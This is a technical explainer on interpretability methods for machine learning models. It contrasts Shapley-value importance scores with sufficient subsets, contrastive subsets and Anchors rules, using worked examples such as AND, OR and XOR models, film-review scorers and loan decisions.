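# Feature subsets and causal graphs as alternatives to feature importance scores

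## What importance scores leave out when features act together

A machine learning model is a function that takes an input and returns an output, such as the probability that a film review is positive or a decision on a loan application. Many models, especially neural networks, compute the output through so many intermediate steps that nobody can tell from the parameters why the model made a particular prediction. Researchers have therefore developed many explanation methods. Most of the widely used ones consider one input at a time, called the *instance*, and describe it by its *features*. Features are the parts of the input that an explanation can refer to, such as the words of a sentence, the columns of a table, or the patches of an image.

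Predictions are usually explained with a list of *importance scores*, one per feature, each measuring how much that feature contributed to the prediction. Such a list, called a *flat explanation*, is easy to read, but it has the well-known limitation that it can't show when features act together. In *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) describe a model that rejects a loan applicant with an income of 20,000 and debts of 90,000. A higher income alone might not win the loan, and neither might a smaller debt alone, but it would be odd to conclude that neither feature contributed to the refusal, because the two act together.

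Users can get explanations in two ways. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model, often one that can only feed the model inputs and read its outputs. A *self-explaining model* is trained to produce an explanation together with its prediction. Importance scores can come from either, though the best-known ones are post-hoc.

### Additive scores and the Shapley value

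To find out what a feature contributed, a method has to compare the actual prediction with the one the model would have made without that feature. Most models cannot run on an input with a hole in it, so something has to stand in for the missing value. The simplest stand-in is a *baseline*, a fixed set of values. For the loan model, Patel and colleagues mention two candidates: all zeros (an applicant with no money in the bank) or the averages over the population. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the instance, $x'$ for the baseline and $N$ for the set of all $n$ features. The value of a subset $S$ of features is then

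$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{N\setminus S}) - f(x'),$$

the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their own values and all others sit at the baseline, minus its output when everything sits at the baseline.

Importance scores are *additive* when they sum to $v(N)$, the whole distance between the prediction and the baseline output. Many lists have that property. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing out the gains of a group of players, singles out one of them. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one after another in a random order, and note how far the output moves when feature $i$ arrives. The average of that movement over all possible orders is the feature's score:

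$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists four conditions, and only this formula meets all four. The scores sum to $v(N)$ (efficiency); interchangeable features get equal scores (symmetry); a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each (linearity); and a feature that never changes the output gets zero (dummy).

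This uniqueness holds only for a fixed $v$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compared several ways of choosing $v$ and found that they give very different results. Some can assign a non-zero score to a feature that the model never uses. Instead of using a fixed baseline, a method may draw the replacement values at random. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) also lists a variant that draws them in line with the causal structure of the data. If a method uses a fixed baseline of average values, a person of average height gets a score of zero for height, however heavily the model relies on it, as in an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). For two yes-or-no features, where 1 means present and 0 absent, (0,0) is a natural baseline and keeps the arithmetic short.

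### Interactions and the output scale

Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, define an interaction as any non-additive effect of several features on an outcome. Formally, a function contains an interaction among a set of features if nobody can write it as a sum of smaller functions, each of which leaves out one feature of the set. With two yes-or-no features the test comes down to one number. Let $f(10)$ be the output when only the first feature is present, $f(11)$ the output when both are, and so on. Then

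$$I = f(11) - f(10) - f(01) + f(00)$$

is the effect of switching on both features minus the effects of switching on each alone. Zero means that the separate effects simply add up. A positive value means that the pair does more than its members do singly, and a negative value that their effects overlap or cancel.

The interaction depends on which output $f$ stands for. A typical classifier first computes a *logit*, a score that can be any real number, then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1, and finally compares the probability with a threshold, such as one half, to get a class label. For example, the logit $-4 + 3x_1 + 3x_2$ is a plain sum, so its interaction is exactly 0. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.02 with neither feature, 0.27 with either one and 0.88 with both, so their interaction is about +0.36. The labels are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so their interaction is +1. If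 the constant is −1 instead of −4, the logit's interaction is still 0, but the interaction becomes about −0.50 in the probabilities and −1 in the labels. Anyone who reports that two features do or do not interact therefore has to say which output they mean.

### Different models with the same scores

The labels in the first of those two cases follow the logical AND of the features (1 only if both are present), and in the second case they follow OR (1 if at least one is). A further function of the same kind is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is present. With only two features there are two orders of arrival, so the Shapley value of the first feature at the input (1,1) is

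$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[f(10)-f(00)] + \tfrac12\,[f(11)-f(01)],$$

and the second feature's value has the same shape with the roles exchanged. The table adds two deliberately dull models for comparison, one that averages the features and one that ignores them.

| Model | f(00) | f(10) | f(01) | f(11) | Interaction | Shapley values at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
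| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 and 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under AND, a feature contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second. Under OR, these contributions are reversed. The averages are the same in both cases, so the lists of importance scores are identical. But the difference matters to someone who wants a different outcome, because removing one feature is enough under AND, while both must be removed under OR.

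Shapley values are more misleading for XOR. Each feature adds 1 to the output when it arrives first and subtracts 1 when it arrives second, so both score zero, just like the features of a model that ignores its input. Yet changing either one alone would flip the output. Any method that meets the Shapley conditions must give this result, because $f(11)$ equals $f(00)$, so the scores must sum to zero, and the features have the same role, so the scores must be equal. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) shows a similar problem with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In a neural network that represents XOR, the features got the same scores when both were on as when both were off. A separate score for the pair differed between the two inputs.

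These scores depend partly on the baseline (0,0). If the replacement values come from fair coin flips instead, each feature at (1,1) gets 0.375 under AND, 0.125 under OR and −0.25 under XOR, so the three lists differ. But a list still does not identify the model that produced it. The additive model $0.75x_1 + 0.75x_2$ also gives each feature 0.375, and any list of Shapley values could have come from a model without interaction. The earlier zeros for XOR are for a single prediction. When the scores measure how strongly features and outcome depend on each other across a whole dataset, a Shapley calculation does detect XOR. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) reports 0.265 for each feature, whereas the built-in importance measure of XGBoost, a popular tree-based learner, gave one feature all the credit and the other none. That is an advantage, but two equal positive scores still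 do not identify XOR.

Patel and colleagues give a less artificial example from text, a review which concludes that a film is "not a bad movie" and which the model correctly classifies as positive. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around an instance, gave strongly negative scores to both "not" and "bad". But removing either word makes the model classify the review as negative, so the positive prediction here depends on the two words together.

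### What the scores do contain

Shapley values do include interactions, because the calculation runs through every subset of features. Tsang and colleagues therefore overstate this slightly when they write that the most popular methods, including SHAP (a widely used way of approximating Shapley values), look only at the effects of individual features. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) split a model into main effects of single features, interactions of pairs, interactions of triples and so on. They proved that, for the variant of Shapley values that averages over data, a feature's score is its main effect plus half of every pair interaction it belongs to, a third of every triple interaction, and so on. The same rule holds with a fixed baseline, and it gives the correct scores for the small models. AND has no main effects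 and an interaction of +1, so each feature scores ½. In OR, each feature has a main effect of 1 and the interaction is −1, so each scores 1 − ½ = ½. In XOR, each main effect is also 1 but the interaction is −2, so each feature scores 0.

The scores therefore reflect the interaction, but the reader can't recover it from them. How much that matters depends on what the scores are for. Deleting one feature at a time does worse than Shapley values on OR, where it gives both features a score of zero because removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Shapley values divide the credit between them. They also rank the features and give only one score per feature, whereas a complete account of 20 features would need a term for every subset, more than a million in total. A list of scores may well be the right tool for someone who wants to know roughly which columns of a table a prediction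 depends on, and whose model is close to additive.

An importance score can mislead a reader who takes it as the answer to "what happens if this feature changes?". *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of the model $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ at the input (1,1,1), with independent features that average zero. All three features get the same score because $X_2$ and $X_3$ split an interaction of 2 between them, but setting either of those two to zero would move the output twice as far as setting $X_1$ to zero. A feature's main effect and its share of an interaction can also cancel. Hiabu and colleagues consider $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where the features have mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -0.7$, the first feature has a main effect of +0.4 and a half-share of the interaction of −0.4, so its score is 0 and a reader would conclude that it didn't matter. Both examples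 support the conclusion of *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that the Shapley value matches common intuition about importance in additive models but is "conceptually limited" outside them, even when the features are independent and the dispute over replacement values doesn't arise.

### Where the alternatives come from

Reviews of the field now routinely raise this complaint. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) covers more than 110 methods for explaining language-processing models, and names as one of the open challenges that most methods capture the contributions of individual features but miss their interactions. The survey's classification helps to sort the possible remedies because it separates two easily confused properties of an explanation, its unit and its form. The *unit* is what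 the explanation uses to account for the prediction, and the survey's list includes input features, training examples, neurons, concepts and feature interactions. The *form* is how the explanation presents its content, and the survey gives visualizations, importance scores, natural language and causal graphs as typical forms. A gradient method, for example, has input features as its unit and importance scores as its form.

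In this scheme, a method that scores pairs or larger groups of features changes the unit from single features to groups, but its output is still a score. Such methods recover the interaction in every row of the table above, but *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores for pairs fail on an XOR of three features.

Lyu and colleagues recommend "more flexible forms of explanation instead of flat importance scores", such as feature subsets and causal graphs. Their survey includes causal graphs in its list of forms, but the systems it cites for them write out proofs in which each step links some statements to a conclusion. This is a looser sense of "causal" than in a graph that shows what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable. The list does not include feature subsets. The survey's example of them is Anchors, a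 method that looks for the smallest set of words to keep such that the prediction stays the same, yet its comparison table places Anchors in a family whose only form is importance scores. The recommendation is a suggestion for future work, but the survey does cite one result in favour of subsets, in which users predicted a model's decisions on unseen examples more accurately with Anchors than with LIME, whose output is a flat list.

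One alternative to a flat list of importance scores is a *sufficient subset*, a set of features whose values, if held fixed, keep the prediction the same. The other is a *causal graph*, in which an arrow from variable A to variable B means that setting A can change B directly.

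## Sufficient subsets, the features that are enough for a prediction

Whether some features are enough for a prediction depends on what happens to the others. The others can stay at a baseline, vary at random or take any values. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts existing methods into three kinds based on this choice.

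### Three kinds of sufficiency

Write $S$ for the subset, $\bar S$ for the remaining features, and $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for an input that takes the features in $S$ from the instance $x$ and the rest from some other input $z$. Here $f$ returns the predicted label, and $x'$ is again the baseline. *Baseline sufficiency* requires

$$f(x_S; x'_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

One run of the model shows whether the subset is sufficient, but only for that baseline. For text, a common baseline is the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word that many language models are trained with.

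*Probabilistic sufficiency* replaces the single baseline with a perturbation distribution $\mathcal D$, from which a method draws values for the other features. The label must survive with at least a chosen probability $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

Anchor rules are based on probabilistic sufficient subsets. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks for an explanation at $\delta = 0.95$ after a bank refuses their application. The explanation lists a few features of the application, chosen so that the bank would also refuse 95% of the applicants who share them.

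*Robust sufficiency* allows no exceptions:

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)\quad\text{for every } z.$$

In research that uses formal logic to study explanations, *sufficient reason* and *abductive explanation* usually mean this kind of subset. It suits safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample may matter. It is also very strict, because one bizarre combination of values for the features outside $S$ disqualifies the subset if it changes the prediction. For numerical inputs, some methods therefore check only the values within a small distance of $x$.

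All three definitions test the model on inputs that keep part of the instance and replace the rest. These inputs, such as a sentence with half its words masked, are often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The model still returns a label for them, but that label may poorly reflect how the model behaves on ordinary sentences.

### Minimal and minimum subsets

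The set of all features is always sufficient, so sufficiency is of little use without a limit on size. Researchers use two limits, both defined in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022). A sufficient subset is *minimal* if no smaller subset of it is sufficient, and *minimum* if no sufficient subset has fewer features.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows the difference between minimal and minimum sufficient subsets with the model $x_1 \lor (x_2 \land x_3)$ at the input (1,1,1). The model could describe a bank that lends to anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a high income and low debts. For an applicant who has all three, {guarantor} is a minimum sufficient subset. The subset {income, debts} is minimal, because neither feature is enough alone, but it isn't minimum, because {guarantor} is smaller.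 If a method returned only minimum subsets, this applicant wouldn't learn from it that their income and debts were also enough to get the loan.

### AND, OR and the subsets that can flip a prediction

Sufficient subsets distinguish the two models that Shapley values could not. At the input (1,1), AND has one minimal sufficient subset, {1,2}, because the label can change to 0 if either feature is not fixed. OR has two, {1} and {2}. These subsets are the same for robust sufficiency and for the baseline (0,0). With probabilistic sufficiency, the subsets depend on the threshold. If the replacement values come from fair coin flips, OR returns 1 three times out of four with no feature fixed, so at $\delta = 0.7$ the empty set is sufficient, which gives the reader no information about the two features.

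A related kind of subset contains features whose change can alter the prediction. $S$ is *contrastive* if some $z$ exists with

$$f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \ne f(x).$$

Here the features in $S$ move while the others stay put. The minimal contrastive subsets of AND at (1,1) are {1} and {2}, since changing either feature is enough to lose the label. For OR, the only one is {1,2}. The two models have thus swapped their subsets:

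| Model | Label at (1,1) | Minimal sufficient subsets (robust) | Minimal contrastive subsets | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | {1,2} | {1} and {2} | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | {1} and {2} | {1,2} | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| XOR | 0 | {1,2} | {1} and {2} | 0 and 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | the empty set | none | 0 and 0 |

The last two rows have identical Shapley values but different subsets. AND and XOR have the same subsets at this input but different Shapley values, so neither form of explanation contains all the information in the other. Whether a subset is sufficient also depends on the definition of sufficiency. With the baseline (0,0), the empty set is sufficient for XOR, because $f(00)$ and $f(11)$ are both 0.

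The swap between AND and OR is an instance of a general rule that Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved for robust sufficiency in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. The minimal sufficient subsets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and the reverse also holds. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. If a sufficient subset shared no feature with some contrastive subset, one could hold the sufficient subset fixed and flip the prediction by changing the contrastive one, which sufficiency rules out. Conversely, if a subset hits every contrastive subset, the features outside it contain no contrastive subset, so changing them cannot flip the prediction. For the bank with the guarantor rule, the sufficient subsets {guarantor} and {income, debts} give the contrastive subsets {guarantor,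 income} and {guarantor, debts}, so the applicant has to lose the guarantor and one of the other two to lose the loan. It also follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient subset exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive one, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a proposition.

A sufficient subset is easy to overlook, even in a tiny model. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skips" for any long text. For short texts it predicts "reads", unless the text is a follow-up in a thread and the author is unknown. For a short text that opens a new thread and has a known author, they name {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient subset, but {short, known author} also guarantees "reads". By their own theorem, if {short, new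 thread} were the only one, changing the thread alone would flip the prediction, and it doesn't. The minimal contrastive subsets are {length} and {thread, author}.

### Two correct explanations of one prediction

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, compared Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets on simple, transparent models. Their first model rates film reviews between −1 and 1. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these. Camburu and colleagues count scores as different if they are at least 0.1 apart, and they test a subset by deleting or blanking out the other words. This is baseline sufficiency applied to a score instead of a label.

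The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" gets 0.9. Only three words affect this score, and they can arrive in six orders. Each row below shows how much a word adds when it arrives:

| Order of arrival | "good" | "nice" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| very, nice, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
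| good, nice, very | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| good, very, nice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.417** | **0.367** | **0.117** |

By these numbers, "nice" matters about three times as much as "very". Yet the only minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}, which leaves out "nice". Both explanations are right about the model. It returned 0.9 because the input contained "very good", so it never checked for "nice". If "good" were missing, however, "nice" would still produce a score of 0.7, and "very" would have no effect.

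Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), calls a minimal sufficient subset a *pointwise* explanation because it concerns the features the model uses on this instance in isolation. It calls Shapley values a *neighbourhood* explanation because they average over many altered versions of the instance. Camburu also found signs that researchers had taken the neighbourhood view for granted. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP, had asked people to divide a payment among three workers who scored 5, 4 and 0, where the total payment equalled the highest score. All participants answered 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. A minimal sufficient subset would contain only the first worker. But Lundberg and Lee didn't report how many people took part or what instructions they had, so the result is weak evidence that people generally prefer one view. Other researchers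 had compared subset and Shapley methods by how well they found the "true" features of a synthetic model, which is fair only where the two views agree.

### Redundancy, cancellation and artefacts

Shapley values and sufficient subsets can each show something that the other does not. The same film model gives the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" a score of 0.7. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", which don't show whether the model needed both words or whether one made the other superfluous. A minimal sufficient subset contains no redundant features, and here it is {"nice"}, so the model did not need "good" as well. However, this subset is only baseline-sufficient, because if the other words could change freely, they might include "very good" and raise the score to 0.9.

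Subsets do worse when features cancel each other out. Camburu and colleagues examined such cases with a model of beer reviews that attaches each sentiment word to the nearest aspect of the beer (taste, smell or appearance). "Amazing" counts 1, "good" and "refreshing" 0.6, "peculiar" −0.3, "bad" −0.6 and "horrible" −1. The overall rating is the sum over the aspects, cut off at −1 and 1. In the review "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the good smell and the bad taste cancel, so the rating is 1. The minimal sufficient subset they give is {"amazing", "appearance"}, so a reader can't tell from it that the model also used the smell and taste. The Shapley values include all the words, but they don't show that the cancellation is exact. They also give 0.15 to "smell" and only 0.03 to "taste", although the model treats the aspects alike.

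Sometimes several subsets are valid. A version of the model that rates only the taste gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6. "Tastes" and either adjective are enough for that score, so {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"} are both minimal and sufficient. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each adjective, which doesn't show whether one adjective is enough or both are necessary. But many subset methods return only one subset. SIS can return several, but only if they share no features, so it would miss the second subset here because both contain "Tastes".

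The remaining difficulty is that blanking out words can change how the model links those that remain. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", only the first "amazing" concerns the taste. But if a method blanks out "smell" and the first "amazing", the model links the second one to "Tastes", the nearest aspect left, and {"Tastes", second "amazing"} passes the test for sufficiency. This subset is an artefact of the test and played no part in how the model rated the actual review. The Shapley values are a better guide here, because they give 0.42 to the first "amazing" and only 0.08 to the second. The cancellation example contains artefacts too, although the paper does not list them. By the model's rules, {"amazing", "smell"} and {"amazing", "taste"} also give a rating of 1.

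Shapley values have artefacts in other cases too. A version that rates only the smell gives −0.3 to "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", and the minimal subset {"peculiar", "smell"} is exactly right. When "Tastes" is blank, however, "horrible" describes the smell instead, and the rating gets worse. "Tastes" therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", the word that actually decided the rating.

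Camburu and colleagues conclude that the two forms describe different facts about a model, that researchers should state which form their method produces, and that users may understand more if they see both. With both explanations of the 0.7 film review, a user can infer that "nice" was enough and that "good" was redundant here but would matter elsewhere. In the cancellation example, the user can see that "good" and "bad" affect the model but are unnecessary, which suggests that they offset each other. These arguments rest on hand-built models. Camburu and colleagues expect the same problems in neural networks, which are known to sometimes rely on simple word combinations, but they did not test whether people benefit from seeing both explanations.

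### What a two-feature subset proves

A subset such as {"very", "good"} looks like the interaction that a flat list leaves out. In the film model the two words do interact. But a minimal sufficient subset with two features can also come from a model whose score is a plain sum. Take two yes-or-no features $a$ and $b$ with the logit

$$0.6a + 0.6b - 1,$$

and let the model predict "positive" when the logit is above zero. The logit is −1 with neither feature, −0.4 with either one and 0.2 with both. Only the pair gives a positive label, so at (1,1) the one minimal sufficient subset is {a, b}. Yet this logit contains no interaction, just like the earlier $-4 + 3x_1 + 3x_2$. It simply takes both features to cross the threshold.

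A linear model from Subercaseaux and colleagues is an extreme example. It has 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000 and each of the others a weight of 1, and the model predicts 1 if the weighted sum reaches 1,250. When all features are present, every minimal robust subset consists of the first feature and 250 of the others. The score contains no interactions, but a reader given these 251 features might infer a large one. The subset's size also depends heavily on the kind of sufficiency. If the other features are fair coin flips, the first feature alone keeps the prediction with a probability above 0.999999.

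A label of 0 or 1, however, cannot be a sum of separate effects if it depends on more than one feature, because a sum with two varying terms takes at least three values. A minimal robust subset of two features therefore proves that the labels contain an interaction. But this shows little more than that the model uses more than one feature, which is true of almost any classifier.

A sufficient subset with a single feature does not rule out an interaction. With the logit $3a + 3b + 5ab - 1$, either feature is enough for a positive label, so the minimal sufficient subsets are {a} and {b}, yet the logit contains an interaction of 5. A subset shows *joint sufficiency*, meaning that its features together are enough to guarantee this decision. Whether their effects on the score are additive has to be measured separately.

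### When adding features breaks sufficiency

Under robust sufficiency, a sufficient subset always stays sufficient when it grows, because fixing another feature only removes inputs for which the prediction must hold.

Baseline sufficiency does not guarantee this. In the review "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the subset {"peculiar", "smell"} gives the right smell rating of −0.3. Adding "horrible" while "Tastes" stays blank makes the model apply "horrible" to the smell, and the rating falls to −1. Adding "Tastes" as well restores −0.3. If "amazing" replaced "horrible" and "Tastes" were blank, the model's rules would raise the rating from −0.3 to $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, changing its sign.

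Probabilistic sufficiency can fail in the same way, as Arenas and colleagues show with a decision tree on three yes-or-no features. Their reported probabilities imply that the tree predicts 1 unless exactly two features are 1, so it predicts 1 for the input (1,1,1). If no features are fixed and each is a fair coin flip, the tree predicts 1 with probability 5/8. Fixing one or two features at 1 lowers this probability to 1/2, and fixing all three raises it to 1.

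This matters when searching for a minimal subset by starting with all the features and dropping one at a time. At $\delta = 5/8$, the search would stop immediately because dropping any single feature from the full set breaks sufficiency. It would return all three features, even though the empty set is sufficient. With robust sufficiency, the same search always ends in a minimal subset. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that averaging the probability over all inputs also removes the problem for probabilistic sufficiency, but the average describes the whole model and no longer explains a particular prediction.

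### How many subsets there can be

Even under robust sufficiency, a prediction can have far more minimal subsets than anyone could read. Suppose a model has 20 features, each a vote for or against, and predicts "yes" if at least 11 are in favour. If all 20 are in favour, then any 11 of them secure the result and no 10 do. The number of minimal sufficient subsets is therefore

$$\binom{20}{11} = 167{,}960.$$

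These subsets are also all the same minimum size, so asking for the smallest one does not narrow the choice. The contrastive subsets are no easier to list. At least ten votes must change to change the result, so there are 184,756 of them. For majority votes of this kind, the number of subsets grows almost as fast as $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of features.

A method that shows one of these subsets lists 11 voters and omits nine others who voted the same way, so a reader could easily think the nine were irrelevant. A flat list does much better here because it gives each voter a Shapley value of 0.05, which shows that they all had equal weight. However, it doesn't show that 11 votes are enough.

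For some models, the minimal contrastive subsets are easier to list. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that an algorithm can list all of them for a decision tree in time polynomial in the size of the tree and the number of features, which is not possible in general for the minimal sufficient subsets. Another option is to represent all the subsets in a single logical formula. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) uses a formula called the *complete reason* behind a decision, from which one can derive every minimal sufficient and every minimal contrastive subset. In the guarantor example, the complete reason is "guarantor, or income and debts". In the vote example, it is "at least 11 of these 20", which is far shorter than the list of subsets, but the complete reason for a complicated model's decision may still be too long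 to read.

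## Anchors, if-then rules found by sampling

An anchor is a probabilistic sufficient subset written as an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the method in *Anchors*, two years after they published LIME, partly because readers could misapply LIME's scores. In their example, a neural network labels a sentence containing "not bad" as positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive score. A reader who applies this score to a sentence containing "not good" will expect the wrong label. The anchors are {"not", "bad"} for the positive prediction and {"not", "good"} for the negative one, so the reader can see which words go together and when each rule applies.

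### Precision and coverage

A rule $A$ is a list of conditions that must all hold. For text, each condition is the presence of a particular word. For images it is the presence of a patch, and for tables it is a category ("married") or a range ("age between 28 and 37"). Write $A(z)=1$ if the input $z$ meets every condition, $D$ for the perturbation distribution around the instance $x$, and $D(z\mid A)$ for the distribution of perturbed inputs that satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues define *precision* as the share of these inputs that keep the label of $x$, and *coverage* as the share of all perturbed inputs to which the rule applies:

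$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb E_{D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf 1_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb E_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr].$$

The rule is an anchor if $A(x)=1$ and $\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau$. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95. This is the earlier condition for probabilistic sufficiency, with $\tau$ as the threshold instead of $\delta$, except that a condition on a numerical column lets the value vary within a range, while a sufficient subset fixes it.

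Many rules can pass this test, including very long ones that apply to hardly anything except $x$. Among the rules that pass, the method looks for the one with the highest coverage:

$$\max_A\ \mathrm{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\bigl[\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability appears because the method estimates the precision from samples, as nobody can compute it exactly for an arbitrary model. $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the samples were misleading, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to 0.05. The method therefore uses 95% in two ways, for the share of inputs that keep the label and for the confidence that this share is high enough.

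The result depends on $D$, which differs by data type. For text, the 2018 paper replaces words outside the rule with similar words that are the same part of speech. For tables, it holds the rule's conditions fixed and copies all the other columns from a single random row of a validation set. For images, it keeps the patches in the rule and covers the rest with another picture.

For a model that predicts whether a loan will go bad, one anchor is a credit score of at most 649. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, one anchor includes the conditions "male" and "black", and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. They also explain a system that answers questions about a photo of a dog. When asked what animal is in the picture, it answers "dog". The anchor for this answer is the single word "What", and the system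 also answers "dog" when asked "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?".

### How the search builds a rule

With $n$ possible conditions there are $2^n$ possible rules, too many to test one by one. The method starts from the empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds conditions. At each stage it keeps a *beam*, a short list of the $B$ most promising rules, with $B=10$ in the 2018 paper. One round goes as follows:

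1. Extend every rule in the beam by one condition in all possible ways. Discard any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far.
2. Estimate the precision of the remaining candidates and keep the best $B$.
3. Check which of these reach the threshold $\tau$. If the samples don't settle the matter for a rule, draw more until they do.
4. If a rule passes and has higher coverage than the best anchor so far, store it as the new best.

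The rounds continue until no candidates are left, and the algorithm then returns the stored rule. Discarding candidates in the first step is safe because adding a condition can never increase a rule's coverage.

The second step takes the most computation, since every sample requires a run of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), in which a gambler wants to find the best-paying machines with as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. A pull means drawing one input that satisfies the rule and running the model on it, and the payout is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes.

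The algorithm they use for this, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for the precision of every candidate. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly samples from the candidate with the highest estimated precision and from whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit. It stops when that upper limit is no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ above the first candidate's lower limit; the 2018 paper sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. The version for a beam does the same at the border between the best $B$ candidates and the rest. Most samples therefore go to candidates that are hard to tell apart, and few go to clearly bad rules.

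As a toy example of the search, suppose a model rates a text as positive only if it contains both "not" and "bad", and the instance is "This movie is not bad". Each word outside the rule stays in the text with probability 1/2. The fourth column of the table is for a second model, which rates a text as positive if it contains both words or neither.

| Rule | Coverage | Precision, "both" model | Precision, "both or neither" model |
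|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {"movie"} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {"not"} or {"bad"} alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {"not", "bad"} | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

With the "both" model, precision rises from 1/4 to 1/2 to 1 as the search adds "not" and "bad". This pair is the only two-word rule that passes, and its coverage is 1/4. Any third word would halve the coverage, so the search stops. In a review of 100 words, the beam could not hold every single-word rule, but "not" and "bad" would still be easy to pick out, because their precision of 1/2 exceeds the 1/4 of the other 98 words by more than the tolerance of 0.1.

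The coverage of 1/4 reflects only the two coin flips, not how many real reviews contain "not" and "bad". If each word occurs once, a rule with $k$ words has a coverage of $2^{-k}$ under this distribution, so the shortest rule has the highest coverage.

Confirming a rule with perfect precision doesn't take many samples. If the true precision were below 0.95, the chance that $n$ sampled inputs all kept the label would be less than $0.95^n$. This bound first drops below 5% at $n=59$, so 59 samples that all keep the label show with 95% confidence that the precision is at least 0.95. If one sample changes the label, the number needed rises to 93. These figures apply to a single rule chosen in advance. The search needs more samples because it tests many rules and checks the results repeatedly, which gives a bad rule more chances to pass by luck.

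### When single words give no signal

The search relies on each part of a good rule raising precision on its own. This fails for the "both or neither" model, where each single word has a precision of 1/2, the same as the empty rule, and only the complete pair does better. In the first round, the search therefore cannot distinguish "not" or "bad" from "movie" by precision.

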